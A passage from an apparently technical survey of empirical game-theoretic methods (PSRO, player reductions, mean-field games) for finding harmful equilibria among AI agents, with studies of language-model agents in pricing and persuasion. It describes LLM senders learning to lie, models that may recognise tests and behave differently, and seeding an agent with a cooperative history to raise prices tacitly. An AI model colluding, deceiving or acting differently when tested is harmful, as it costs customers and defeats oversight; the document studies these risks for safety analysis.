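where μ(ν) is the population's distribution and π(ν) means drawing a policy from ν and keeping it throughout. If rewards change continuously with the population, some mixture brings this gain to zero. Muller and colleagues proved that the loop then reaches a mean-field Nash equilibrium, provided that the states and actions are finite and both the search and the best responses are exact. A second version, based on learning algorithms with shrinking regret, finds correlated and coarse correlated equilibria.

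This takes much less training, because each round trains one response against a population, however many agents it represents. But the guarantee applies to a game with infinitely many agents, and doesn't establish that 100 real agents would behave the same way. Finding a mixture can also be a difficult optimisation problem.

### When a few agents make the difference

Suppose any of 100 agents can report a fault, and reporting lowers the reporter's payoff by 1. If at least one agent reports, every agent gets 2. If nobody does, the agents get nothing and the fault harms outsiders. In the full game's symmetric equilibrium, each agent reports with a probability of 0.7%, so nobody reports about half the time. The approximations give very different answers.

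| Method | Probability that an agent reports | Chance that none of 100 agents report | Regret in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full game | 0.7% | 50% | 0 |
| Deviation-preserving, four players | 21% | about 1 in 10 billion | 0.21 |
| Twins | 50% | practically zero | 0.5 |
| Mean-field | 0% | 100% | 1 |

Deviation-preserving and twins reduction make the failure look almost impossible because they give each agent fewer others to rely on than in the full game. In the mean-field game the failure is certain, because one report among infinitely many agents changes nothing and only lowers the reporter's payoff. The payoff also jumps as soon as any positive share of the population reports, which violates the continuity condition in the existence theorem. Simulating each mixture with 100 agents would expose the errors through the regret in the last column, but it wouldn't by itself reveal the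 correct equilibrium.

A mean-field model can miss failures that occur past a threshold, even when its equilibrium is correct. If 100 agents each independently use a shared service half the time, and the service fails when 60 or more use it at once, it fails in 2.8% of runs. The mean-field model predicts no failures because it assumes an infinite population, in which exactly half the agents use the service at once.

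A small coalition disappears for the same reason. Five agents out of 100 might profit from acting together, but five agents out of infinitely many have no effect on the population. Deviation-preserving reduction also misses their joint move, because it changes the other agents' strategies in blocks of 33. An analyst who already knows which agents matter can give them a separate role with no reduction and use a few players to represent everyone else. Wiedenbeck and Wellman show how to extend all three reductions to games with roles.

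### Training every response from shared data

When the agents all differ, PSRO has to train a separate response for each one in every round. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) reduces the number of episodes this requires. All agents play the current solution together, and the analyst trains every agent's response on the same recorded episodes. If each of *n* agents previously needed its own set of episodes, this reduces the number of sets from *n* to one.

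The drawback is that recordings of current behaviour contain little information about other behaviour. In Kuhn poker, a tiny game, the basic method worked nearly as well as ordinary PSRO. In the larger Leduc poker, it stalled at a worse solution because the profitable responses needed moves that the recordings rarely contained.

Adding exploration helped, and in the best version each agent plays the current solution half the time and its partly trained new response the other half. This came close to the accuracy of ordinary PSRO on Leduc poker with one million training episodes instead of two million. Training the responses separately in every tenth round closed the remaining gap and raised the total to 1.1 million episodes. The version with exploration also roughly matched PSRO in three simulated movement games.

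Bighashdel and colleagues treated every test as a game between two players or two teams, so their results don't show the larger saving expected with many agents. Their error bound covers only two-player zero-sum games. If exploration has probability δ, payoffs have range *R* and each response is within ε of the best, the final regret is at most ε + 2*R*δ. At δ = 0.5, which performed best, this bound is at least as large as the whole payoff range, so only experiments support that version.

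With many agents, exploration also changes what each one trains against. If 100 agents each explore 10% of the time, about ten of them are exploring at any moment. A response trained against them may miss a gain that exists when no one is exploring, which would make a harmful profile look more stable than it is. The analyst can guard against this by training separate responses to a profile before reporting it as an equilibrium.

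### Equilibria in which agents take different parts

Analysts normally use player reductions, regression models of symmetric games and mean-field methods to find symmetric equilibria. Every finite symmetric game has at least one symmetric equilibrium, but it may also have asymmetric ones, which can be worse for outsiders.

Suppose ten sellers each choose one of ten towns. A seller alone in a town charges a monopoly price and earns 10, while sellers that share a town compete their profits down to zero. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each seller picks a town at random, and on average 3.9 towns pay monopoly prices. If each seller takes a different town, all ten towns pay monopoly prices. This is also an equilibrium, because a seller that moved would have to share a town and would earn nothing. It is the most harmful equilibrium, but a search limited to symmetric profiles cannot find it.

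Giving every seller its own role would let the analyst represent this outcome, but the number of profiles would rise from 92,378 to ten billion. The analyst could use fewer profiles by instead giving each agent a number and letting strategies depend on it. "Serve the town with my number" is then a single strategy that all ten sellers can share, and deviation-preserving reduction would correctly identify it as an equilibrium. PSRO may still not find it, because when the other sellers choose towns at random, a seller using this strategy earns no more than with any other, so the analyst may have to add it by hand, as with grim trigger.

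## Language-model agents as players

An analyst may have to add a strategy such as "serve the town with my number" by hand, because it earns no reward in training. A language model might suggest it after reading a description of the game. Researchers have started to use language models as response oracles of this kind. Language models are also becoming the agents that analysts most want to study. Both uses raise questions that hardly matter for a simple bidding rule, including what counts as a strategy and whose payoff belongs in the table.

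### What counts as a strategy

A language-model agent is a model together with everything that shapes its output, such as the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before any conversation) and the tools it can use. The strategy is this whole combination, so changing any part of it makes a new strategy.

| Part of the strategy | Example of a deviation | How an oracle could search |
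|---|---|---|
| Model | Replace a small model with a large one | Try each available model |
| System prompt | Ask for an assertive tone instead of a calm one | Generate prompts and test them |
| Tools | Add a second data source | Try each combination of tools |
| Memory | Keep a record of rivals' past prices | Try different records and lengths |
| Weights | Fine-tune the model on profit | Reinforcement learning |
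| Program | Replace the model with code that it wrote | Have a model write and revise code |

Changing only the model can reverse an agent's behaviour. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) paired ten open-weight models in five two-player games. In chicken, the 8-billion-parameter Granite 4.1 model refused to give way in 96% of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions always gave way. In Cournot competition, the Llama and Qwen models competed aggressively, but most Granite and Mistral models cooperated.

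The analyst has to decide which parts of an agent may change, because regret counts only the gains from permitted changes. Suppose two sellers' models keep prices high under every prompt on the analyst's list. Neither seller gains by switching prompts, so their pair of prompts is an equilibrium, but a seller that fine-tuned its model to undercut the other might earn more. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) defines equilibrium over prompts this way. The survey *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding et al., 2026) notes that such equilibria can differ from the Nash equilibria of the underlying game.

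### Who the player is

The player could be the model or the firm that deploys it. If the player is the model, the payoff is whatever the prompt tells the model to pursue, and regret measures how well it plays. If the player is the firm, the payoff is profit, and regret measures what the firm could gain by reconfiguring its agent. The firm's regret usually better predicts whether a harmful pattern will last, because the firm decides whether to change the agent.

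A firm also pays for computation, and this cost can change its best response. Mammadli and colleagues scored each model on its game payoff alone and on an equal-weight combination of payoff and low cost. Larger models tended to earn slightly higher payoffs (correlation with size 0.37) but lower combined scores (−0.54). Firms may also fail to find their best model by trial and error. The best automatic selector in the study, which learned only from the result of each round, did worse than the best single model. Each selector had only one run of 300 rounds, so this comparison is tentative.

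The equilibria can change more drastically when one company controls several agents. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) treats AI providers as the players. Each provider instructs many clients, who meet at random, and maximises their total payoff. If every provider instructs clients in only one role, such as buyer, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the original game. New outcomes can arise only if a provider may instruct several participants in the same interaction.

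One example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get −2 each, two defectors get −4 each, and a lone defector gets 0 while its partner gets −5. One provider advises 90% of the clients and the other advises 10%. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells its clients to cooperate, because they mostly meet one another. The small provider tells its clients to defect, because they mostly meet cooperators. The large provider's clients average −2.3, and the small provider's clients average −0.4.

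Treating the provider as the player also removes the harmless equilibrium in the ten-agent data-feed game. Seven independent agents gain by moving to the feed together, so a provider that configures seven of them and wants their highest total payoff will move them, whatever the other three do. The only equilibrium left is all-shared, with a harm of 100. An analyst who tested the agents one at a time would still find all-independent stable.

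Shaki and colleagues also prove a version of the folk theorem for approximate equilibria among providers that interact repeatedly. It holds even though no client can tell which provider advised its opponent. The model assumes that clients always follow their provider's advice and that providers care about their clients as a group. Shaki and colleagues acknowledge that today's systems typically aim to give each user a useful answer, so the results concern what providers could do if their objectives changed.

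### Searching over prompts

*Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel et al., 2024) introduced a response oracle that searches over prompts. Each strategy in its PSRO loop is an instruction, such as to use a calm, assertive or submissive tone. To fill the payoff table, two models converse under each pair of instructions, and another model scores each side's payoff from the conversations. The oracle then has a language model propose new instructions, tests each one against the current equilibrium mixture, and adds the one with the highest payoff.

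The oracle needs no training, but it can find only what the language model suggests. In a variant, the oracle keeps generating instructions until one gives the agent a higher payoff than its current one.

Gemp and colleagues tested three two-player games: agreeing on a meeting day, trading fruit and debating. In fruit trading, the oracle added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic" to the original tones, and the final equilibrium consisted mainly of assertive, angry and enthusiastic traders. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing the gains from an agreement, instead selected "calm". Gemp and colleagues suggest that both traders might do better than at the equilibrium if they stayed calm.

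Their main measurements used a different solver, which chose from a fixed list of instructions at each turn. They generated 200 games of each kind and compared the solver with a model given no particular instruction. Against an unguided opponent, a player that switched from no guidance to the solver's advice gained an average of 0.106 in debate, 0.037 in scheduling and 0.038 in fruit trading. When both players followed the advice, a player could still gain 0.024, 0.010 and 0.009 in those games by deviating. These figures show that the solver chose well among the listed instructions, but they do not measure how well the oracle finds new ones.

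*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies prompt search to games in which a sender chooses what to reveal to a receiver. In one game, a professor writes recommendation letters and wants every student hired, but only a third of the students are strong. The employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one. A professor who can commit to a policy does best by recommending every strong student and half of the weak ones. A recommended student is then equally likely to be strong or weak, so the employer is just willing to hire. Two thirds of the students get jobs, and the employer gains nothing on average.

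Their oracle first picks a category of instruction, such as tone, and then the wording. For games with several rounds, it writes a function that turns the history of play into a new prompt, so the sender can become more or less honest as the game goes on. They also tested a courtroom game and a game about police patrols, always with one sender and one receiver. The baselines were the known optimal policies and an earlier reinforcement learning method.

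With each message reduced to one of two signals, the prompt search reproduced the main pattern of the optimal policies: the sender told the truth about strong candidates and sometimes lied about weak ones. The gain from deviating, averaged over 20 runs, fell to about 0.1 after ten rounds of the search. With free text, which neither baseline could handle, performance was only slightly worse. When the same receiver played several rounds of the game and remembered them, the sender learned to lie more until the receiver retaliated, then settled at a fairly low rate of lying.

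Li and colleagues found that models trained to be honest had trouble hiding information, which slowed the search. They added a step in which another model judged how well each message obscured the truth, and the sender then revised the message. Removing this step made little difference in their tests, but the trouble with hiding information still matters for safety work. An oracle that tends not to deceive may miss a profitable deception, and the analyst may then wrongly conclude that the agents have nothing to gain from deceiving.

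### Writing the strategy as a program

In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write each new strategy as a Python program. The prompt contains the rules of the game and either the code of the opponents in the current equilibrium or a summary of what they do. In the simplest version, the model writes one program and the loop adds it to the table. A second version returns a losing program to the model with its score, for up to ten revisions. The most elaborate version uses AlphaEvolve, a system that keeps many programs, has a model modify them and favours those that score well.

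The method was tested for 20 rounds on repeated rock-paper-scissors, with 1,000 throws per match, and on 100-hand matches of Leduc poker. The resulting strategies were evaluated against 43 hand-written programs in rock-paper-scissors and three fixed strategies in poker.

| Game and method | Average winnings | Loss to the toughest opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **Rock-paper-scissors** | | |
| Programs with revisions | 159.8 | 37.7 |
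| Programs from AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| PSRO with reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| Language model choosing every throw (Gemma 3, 27B) | 193.2 | 67.2 |
| Contextual regret minimisation | 164.8 | 16.3 |
| **Leduc poker** | | |
| Programs from AlphaEvolve | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| PSRO with reinforcement learning | 13.3 | 58.4 |
| Precomputed equilibrium of a single hand | 39.8 | 0.0 |

The written programs clearly beat the reinforcement learning version of PSRO in both games, although older methods remained competitive. The last column understates how much an opponent could win, because a best response to these strategies may not be among the test opponents.

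Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the model's training data probably included discussions of rock-paper-scissors strategies. But the model also used the information about its opponents. Without that information, its programs still won 135 on average but lost 614 to the toughest opponent.

Other papers have used the PSRO loop with strategies that language models write. *COvolve* (2026) sets up a two-player zero-sum game in which one side writes policies and the other writes environments that challenge them. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) uses the loop to search for problem-solving rules.

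Gemp, Li, Hennes and their colleagues all ran their experiments with two players. Extending the oracles to many interchangeable agents seems feasible, because one description of the shared mixture would cover all the opponents. If the agents all differed, each would need its own description, and the prompt could become too long for the model to use well.

Programs also take much less computation to simulate. A language model that picks every throw needs 1,000 calls per match, while a finished program needs none. The earlier budget of 1.1 trillion tokens for ten agents would shrink to the tokens needed to write the programs. But if the deployed agents will be language models, the analyst still has to run those models at any equilibrium found with the programs.

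### Payoffs that depend on wording and scoring

Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten leaves its equilibria unchanged, but it can change what a language model does. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma varied with the size of the payoffs and the language of the prompt. Such differences in wording sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model. A payoff table estimated from a single wording may reflect that wording as much as the game. The analyst can draw a different wording for each run and average over them, as auction simulators do with bidders' values.

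In a negotiation, the analyst also has to work out the payoffs from the text. Gemp and colleagues used a model to do this scoring. In one of their examples, two traders were still haggling when the conversation ended, but the model invented a deal of six kiwis for four blueberries and valued the blueberries at the wrong trader's prices. They tested two scoring models on 3,000 simple fruit-trading dialogues. The larger model's average error was 6% of the payoff range, but 14% when the traders had made a deal. The smaller model's average error was 55%.

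More runs reduce random error but not consistent bias in scoring. If scoring shifted average payoffs by up to 14% of the payoff range, a profile with a measured regret of zero could have a true regret of 28% of the range. It is safer to have the agents enter their final agreement in a fixed format and let ordinary code calculate the payoffs.

Random variation between runs is also large. Mammadli and colleagues cite work that found about five repetitions enough to stabilise results on question-answering tests. In their own games, the share of model pairs they could tell apart levelled off only at about 150 runs. With 150 runs, Hoeffding's bound guarantees a single average payoff only to within 11% of the payoff range, at 95% confidence. That may be enough to rank models, but it is too coarse to confirm most equilibria.

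### When a model update makes the table stale

Companies often update the models behind their agents, but the payoffs in the analyst's table come from the old models. An update affects every profile that includes the changed model and can alter the other agents' payoffs in those profiles too. With ten interchangeable agents and five strategies, each strategy appears in 715 of the 1,001 profiles. Simulating those 715 profiles again at 2,400 runs each takes about 1.7 million runs. If all five strategies use the updated model, the whole table is out of date.

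The proof that bounds the effect of estimation errors also applies to model updates. If an update changes no payoff by more than *d*, it changes no profile's regret by more than 2*d*. But the analyst can't know *d* without testing the new model, and the sharp differences between Granite models suggest that related models may behave very differently. It seems best to treat each version as a new strategy until tests show otherwise.

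Rechecking one known equilibrium takes relatively few runs, about 5,300 for the mixed profile in the earlier budget, but an update can also create a new equilibrium. In the version of the data-feed game where each other user adds only 0.2 to an agent's payoff, all-shared is not an equilibrium. If an update raises this benefit to 0.25, the payoff from all-shared becomes 3.25 and the profile becomes an equilibrium, with a harm of 100. An analyst who rechecked only all-independent would find it as stable as before and miss the new equilibrium. The analyst should also keep a list of very harmful profiles that had low regret and retest those.

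Fixing the model version keeps the table valid for that version, and anyone can do this with open-weight models. It doesn't help with deployed agents whose operators accept updates automatically.

### Models that recognise a test

A strategy is a complete rule for behaviour, so "cooperate in a test and collude in a real market" is a single strategy. If a model can detect that it is in a simulator, the payoff table covers only its behaviour in tests. Extra simulator runs can't correct this, and the estimates of both payoffs and harm may be wrong.

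A model may also recognise the game and recall the textbook answer. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that models playing well-known social dilemmas justified most of their choices at least partly by self-interest and equilibrium reasoning. The same models might reason differently about an identical conflict within a long business task. The analyst can check for this by disguising the game, making the simulator more realistic and comparing the results with logs from real use. If behaviour changes when only the disguise does, the original table predicts deployed behaviour poorly. Even if it doesn't, the model may have recognised every version as a test.

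### Reading the strategy behind a harmful equilibrium

An investigator can see directly from a program's code why a harmful equilibrium is stable, which is hard to learn from a neural network's weights. The best poker program that Hennes and colleagues describe estimates how often its opponent folds and uses that estimate to calculate the value of a raise. Against an opponent that always folds, it raises whatever cards it holds. An investigator can see this in the code before running any hands.

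Investigators can also experiment by editing readable code. Suppose the programs in a pricing simulation keep prices high, and one section of their code cuts prices after a rival does. An investigator can delete that section, rerun the simulation and test whether undercutting becomes profitable. If it does, the threat of retaliation was sustaining the high-price equilibrium. The same edit would be very hard to make in a neural network.

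Long programs can still be hard to follow. The best rock-paper-scissors program combines 32 predictors and weights each one's vote by the fifth power of its recent score. Its comments describe the parts, but few readers could use them to work out the next throw. Comments may also misdescribe the code, so the investigator has to test it.

Prompts are shorter, but they are less reliable as explanations. In fruit trading, "submissive" was the most likely tone in the first equilibrium. Yet when Gemp and colleagues had a model guess which of three tones each message had been written in, it recognised submissive messages only 17% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Some of these errors may be the classifier's, but the label did not describe the messages well. Similarly, an investigator can't tell from an instruction to write a recommendation letter in a positive tone which facts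 the letter will omit. The harmful behaviour may also come from the model rather than the prompt, which the investigator can check by giving the same prompt to other models.

### Safety studies of language-model populations

Very little work from 2026 appears to apply PSRO or empirical games to populations of language-model agents for safety. The closest is probably *CoopEval*, in which Tewolde and colleagues had six models play every match-up in four social dilemmas, one of them with three players. They then used replicator dynamics to simulate a population that shifts towards the more successful models. This is an empirical game in which the strategy is the choice of model, but it has no oracle to add new strategies.

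In the unmodified games, every model defected throughout. Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that can make cooperation an equilibrium. Contracts and mediators worked best. In a contract, players agree on payments that depend on their actions, while a mediator acts for the players that delegate to it. Repeated play was much less effective when partners changed. Under these mechanisms, selection for higher payoffs increased cooperation.

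These results are encouraging when cooperation harms nobody else. But Tewolde and colleagues also prove that each mechanism can support, in equilibrium, any outcome that every player prefers to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. For competing sellers, these outcomes include high prices. The study measures only the players' payoffs, so such collusion would count as a success.

Other safety work includes *GT-HarmBench*, which classifies more than 1,600 AI risk scenarios as two-player games. *MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) searches for designs of multi-agent systems that stay safe when an adversary takes over some of the agents. The designs withstood the strongest attacks that the search found, with little loss of performance, but the game is between one designer and one adversary, not among many self-interested agents. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent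 Policies* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier work on strategic language agents for aiming at task completion rather than the safety of the resulting equilibrium.

None of these studies both trains new strategies for a large population of language-model agents and separately measures the harm to outsiders. Research on algorithmic pricing comes closer, because customers' losses are easy to measure and prompt optimisation has already produced collusion.

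## What the method finds in algorithmic pricing

Most simulation studies of pricing algorithms fix the algorithms in advance and don't test whether a firm would choose to use them.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues gave competing sellers the same Q-learning program. Q-learning keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price in each situation, and updates the estimate for a price after charging it. They ran each experiment 1,000 times and let the programs play until their behaviour settled, typically after hundreds of thousands of rounds. Without communicating, the programs learned to charge well above the competitive price and somewhat below the monopoly price. If one cut its price, the other charged low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to high ones.

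Calvano and colleagues count high prices as collusion only when programs sustain them by rewarding and punishing each other, because a program can also set high prices by mistake. They cite an earlier study in which programs that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits restricted output even more than programs that did weigh future profits, even though programs without memory can't punish rivals.

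But high prices when two copies of a program compete don't show that a firm would choose that program over another. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) models the choice of program as an empirical game, and is the closest existing test of whether the method can find harmful equilibria.

### The pricing game and the collusion index

In each round, two sellers set their prices at the same time, and each customer buys from one of them or from neither. The share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

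$$d_1 = \frac{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(a-p_2)/\mu} + 1}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the prices, *a* = 2 is the quality of both products, and μ = 0.25 sets how readily customers switch (a smaller μ means more readily). A seller's profit is its share times the difference between its price and its cost. If both sellers have a cost of 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and each earns 0.22 per round. At the monopoly price of about 1.92, each earns 0.34. The sellers choose from 15 prices, which run from just below the competitive price up to the monopoly price.

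The collusion index, which Luo and colleagues take from Calvano and colleagues, places the sellers' average profit $\bar r$ on a scale from the competitive profit $\bar r^N$ to the monopoly profit $\bar r^M$:

$$\text{collusion index} = \frac{\bar r - \bar r^N}{\bar r^M - \bar r^N}$$

An average profit of 0.28 gives an index of 50%. The index measures sellers' gains, so it is only a rough guide to customers' losses. By the standard formula for consumer surplus with this kind of demand, moving from the competitive to the monopoly price costs customers about 0.39 per round but raises the two sellers' combined profit by only 0.23. Customers' losses also aren't proportional to the index. If both sellers charge the same price, an index of 50% corresponds to a price of about 1.62, at which customers lose only about 36% of what they would lose under full collusion.

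### Ten ways to set up a seller

Luo and colleagues first trained pairs of Q-learning programs against each other in 500 separate runs, which produced 1,000 policies. Each policy sets the next price according to both prices in the previous round. They scored every policy on how much it earned with its training partner and how much it earned against an opponent playing a best response to it. They then picked out three categories:

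| Category | Earnings with its training partner | Earnings against a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Less colluding | Bottom third | Middle third |
| Colluding | Top third | Bottom third |
| Robust colluding | Top third | Top third |

Similarly, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, "always cooperate" does well with a cooperative partner, but an opponent can exploit it by always defecting. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is robust because the best response to it is to cooperate.

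Policies keep learning after deployment, so a seller also chooses a learning rate α. After charging price *p* in situation *s* and earning *r*, the program updates its estimate *Q* by

$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow Q(s,p) + \alpha\big[\,r + 0.95\,\max_{p'} Q(s',p') - Q(s,p)\,\big]$$

where *s′* is the new situation. With a fast rate of 0.5, one round moves the estimate halfway to the new evidence. The other rates are 0.05 (medium) and 0.005 (slow). Three categories and three rates make nine options, and the tenth starts from random estimates and learns fast. Luo and colleagues call each option a meta-strategy, which has nothing to do with the meta-strategy solver in PSRO.

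To build one empirical game, they drew one policy for each meta-strategy and played every pairing 100 times from random starting prices. If they drew the same policy twice, or a policy and its own training partner, they drew again. They measured payoffs over 10,000 rounds, about three months for a seller that changes its price every 15 minutes. They did this for 40 sets of policies, so each payoff is an average over 4,000 runs, and the 55 distinct pairings took 220,000 runs in total.

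### Equal costs: collusion survives the choice of strategy

When both sellers have a cost of 1, it is an equilibrium for both to use colluding policies with fast learning, and Luo and colleagues report an index of about 70% for it. They also computed the maximum-entropy equilibrium, which spreads probability as evenly as possible across the options. It puts 49% on fast-learning colluding policies and the rest on robust colluding ones, and its index is about 50%.

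These percentages are running averages over 100 rounds. Averages over all 10,000 rounds are lower, about 50% for the pure equilibrium and 35% for the mixed one, presumably because they include the early rounds, when the policies are still adapting. By either measure, the sellers earn well above the competitive profit.

A colluding policy is easy to exploit at first, but fast learning limits the damage. Robust colluding policies tend to do better with slower learning, which preserves their robustness. Luo and colleagues found no credible threats among the trained pairs, where a credible threat is a punishment that is in the punisher's interest to carry out. Customers still pay the high prices, but the pricing therefore might not meet the stricter definition of collusion that Calvano and colleagues use.

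The exact equilibrium is hard to identify. Against a fast colluding policy, five of the ten options earn 0.28 to two decimal places. When Luo and colleagues tried a finer set of learning rates, the equilibrium moved to robust colluding policies, with an index of about 40%. The choice of policy seems sensitive to details like these, though some degree of collusion seems to persist.

The list of options partly explains this. In all 55 pairings, the sellers' average profit is above the competitive level, with an index of roughly 15% or more. Even a pairing of two less collusive policies with fast learning reaches about 50%. Any equilibrium of this table would therefore look at least slightly collusive, and the analysis shows how collusive it is.

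Changing the conditions moves it down. The last column below uses average payoffs over the whole run.

| Change from the basic game | Equilibrium | Index |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both use fast colluding policies | 50% |
| 3,000 rounds instead of 10,000 | 83% slow robust colluding, 17% fast less colluding | about 20% |
| Both costs 0.8 instead of 1 | Both use slow less colluding policies | about 30% |
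| Policies may start with lower profit estimates | 63% fast and 37% medium robust colluding, both with lower estimates | about 25% |

With a shorter run, a seller has less time to recover from being exploited, so it does better by starting with a robust policy. Lower costs make undercutting more profitable. The starting estimates matter because the basic game sets them high, near the profits from full collusion. A policy that earns less than its estimates keeps trying other prices and may end up cooperating, while one with low estimates tends to keep its current prices.

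### Unequal costs: one seller gains by leaving

Luo and colleagues then gave one seller a cost of 1 and the other a cost of 0.8. In equilibrium, the low-cost seller uses policies that collude less, mostly with slow learning. The high-cost seller mixes slow robust colluding policies (76%) with slow colluding ones (24%). They conclude that collusion no longer persists.

Calvano and colleagues found that their result held when the sellers' costs differed. According to Luo and colleagues, the index in that earlier study was still 75.9% when one seller's cost was twice the other's, but both sellers ran the same algorithm with the same settings.

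The payoff tables show how the sellers' choices change the outcome. For example, both sellers might start with the random, fast-learning option, which of the ten options comes closest to two identical untrained programs. One seller then switches to its best option, and the other responds.

| Stage | Equal costs: profits | Index | High-cost and low-cost seller: profits | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
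| Both start from random estimates | 0.29 and 0.29 | 58% | 0.28 and 0.38 | 69% |
| One seller switches | 0.27 and 0.31 | 58% | 0.17 and 0.41 | 38% |
| The other responds | 0.28 and 0.28 | 50% | 0.19 and 0.36 | 27% |

With unequal costs, two identical programs reach 69%, not far from the earlier 75.9%. But the low-cost seller can raise its profit from 0.38 to 0.41 by switching to a slow, less colluding policy, which cuts the high-cost seller's profit from 0.28 to 0.17. The high-cost seller recovers a little by switching to a slow, robust policy. Neither then gains by changing again, even though the low-cost seller earns less than its original 0.38. With equal costs, the same process leaves the sellers at 50%.

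The final index of 27% is lower but not zero, so "no longer persists" is too strong for these payoffs. Calvano and colleagues let their programs learn together for far longer in the earlier study, which probably accounts for some of the gap between the two results. Luo and colleagues found that policies trained together could exceed 80% in the equal-cost game with little or no further learning. Most randomly matched policies that had trained separately and did no further learning earned less than the competitive profit. Giving both sellers programs that trained together therefore builds in coordination that independent firms would have to achieve.

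The findings also depend on which options the firms can choose from. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) analyses a similar game in which firms choose the settings of their learning algorithms. The game has a single equilibrium, with noisy prices only slightly above the competitive level. The highly collusive outcomes, in which neither firm could do better without the other doing worse, all require the firms to choose different settings.

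### Other algorithms and language models

Luo and colleagues repeated the equal-cost analysis with UCB (upper confidence bound), an algorithm that scores each price on its record so far, adds a bonus for prices it has rarely tried, and picks the price with the highest score. In equilibrium, sellers used colluding and robust colluding policies and earned about 0.30 each, an index of 67%. But when Luo and colleagues added the random, fast-learning Q-learning option to the table, sellers chose it with a probability of 48% in the mixed equilibrium, a result that an analyst who tested only UCB would have missed. Most pretrained Q-learning policies can exploit this option, but it is a best response to most UCB policies.

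The language-model agents ran on GPT-5-mini. Each strategy combined a prompt with a record of earlier play, and the payoff table covered six strategies. To limit the cost, Luo and colleagues allowed only four prices and ran each pairing 40 times, for 50 rounds each time.

Two of the six strategies make up the equilibrium. One starts with a record of play against tit-for-tat and a suggestion to predict the rival's strategy and respond to it. The other starts with a record of play against a robust colluding Q-learning policy and no extra advice. When they play each other, each earns 0.31, an index of 75%. The differences between these two strategies are small compared with the sampling error, but the other four would each lose at least 0.047 against the equilibrium mixture, several times the error. The evidence that collusive histories are profitable is therefore fairly good, but the exact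 mixture is uncertain.

Without any record of earlier play, the model charged the competitive price unless the game started at high prices. A firm could therefore raise its profit by giving its agent a simulated history of successful cooperation, without mentioning collusion in the prompt. An agent given the tit-for-tat history could also sometimes restore high prices after a long price war by repeatedly trying them.

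### What observation finds without solving a game

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) placed language-model agents in a market with the same demand formula and a cost of 1. Most of their agents used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. They ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds, and stopped early if prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row. They prompted "patient" agents to value future profit, with a discount factor of 0.95, and "myopic" agents to maximise immediate profit.

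| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two myopic agents | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Patient agent and fixed Q-learning policy | 1.51 | 2% |
| Patient agent and Q-learning policy that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| 32-billion and 14-billion-parameter models | 1.78 | 21% |

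Collusion weakened when the agents differed in patience, data or algorithm, but not when they differed in model size. The larger model led with a fairly steady price and the smaller one learned to follow, although this took 458 rounds on average, compared with 195 for two identical models. Prices never settled in the two Q-learning conditions, so for those the table gives the lowest price in the final round.

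Keppo and colleagues explain the effect of patience and data with a model of grim trigger, the strategy that punishes any price cut forever. If a seller earns *D* by undercutting, *C* by colluding and *N* under competition, and its rival detects a price cut with probability ρ, collusion requires a discount factor of at least

$$\frac{D - C}{D - C + \rho\,(C - N)}$$

In the repeated Traveler's Dilemma from the section on coordinated behaviour, *D*, *C* and *N* are 7, 6 and 2. The threshold is 1/5 with perfect detection, as before, and rises to 1/2 when the detection probability is one quarter.

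Prices also depended on the number of sellers. Keppo and colleagues report prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level with three, four and five patient agents, but they use the competitive price for two sellers in every case. The demand formula gives lower competitive prices for larger markets, about 1.37, 1.33 and 1.31 for three, four and five sellers. Measured against those, the agents' prices were 46%, 23% and 15% higher. Three agents charged 2.00 on average, which is the monopoly price for three sellers. Five agents never settled on a common price, but their lowest final price was still well above the competitive level.

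These experiments measure what each combination of agents does, but not whether firms would choose that combination. For patience, the reported prices are enough to work this out. Putting them into the demand formula gives a small payoff table for one seller. The prices for the mixed pair come from a single representative run.

| | Rival's agent is patient | Rival's agent is myopic |
|---|---|---|
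| **Own agent is patient** | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| **Own agent is myopic** | 0.30 | 0.22 |

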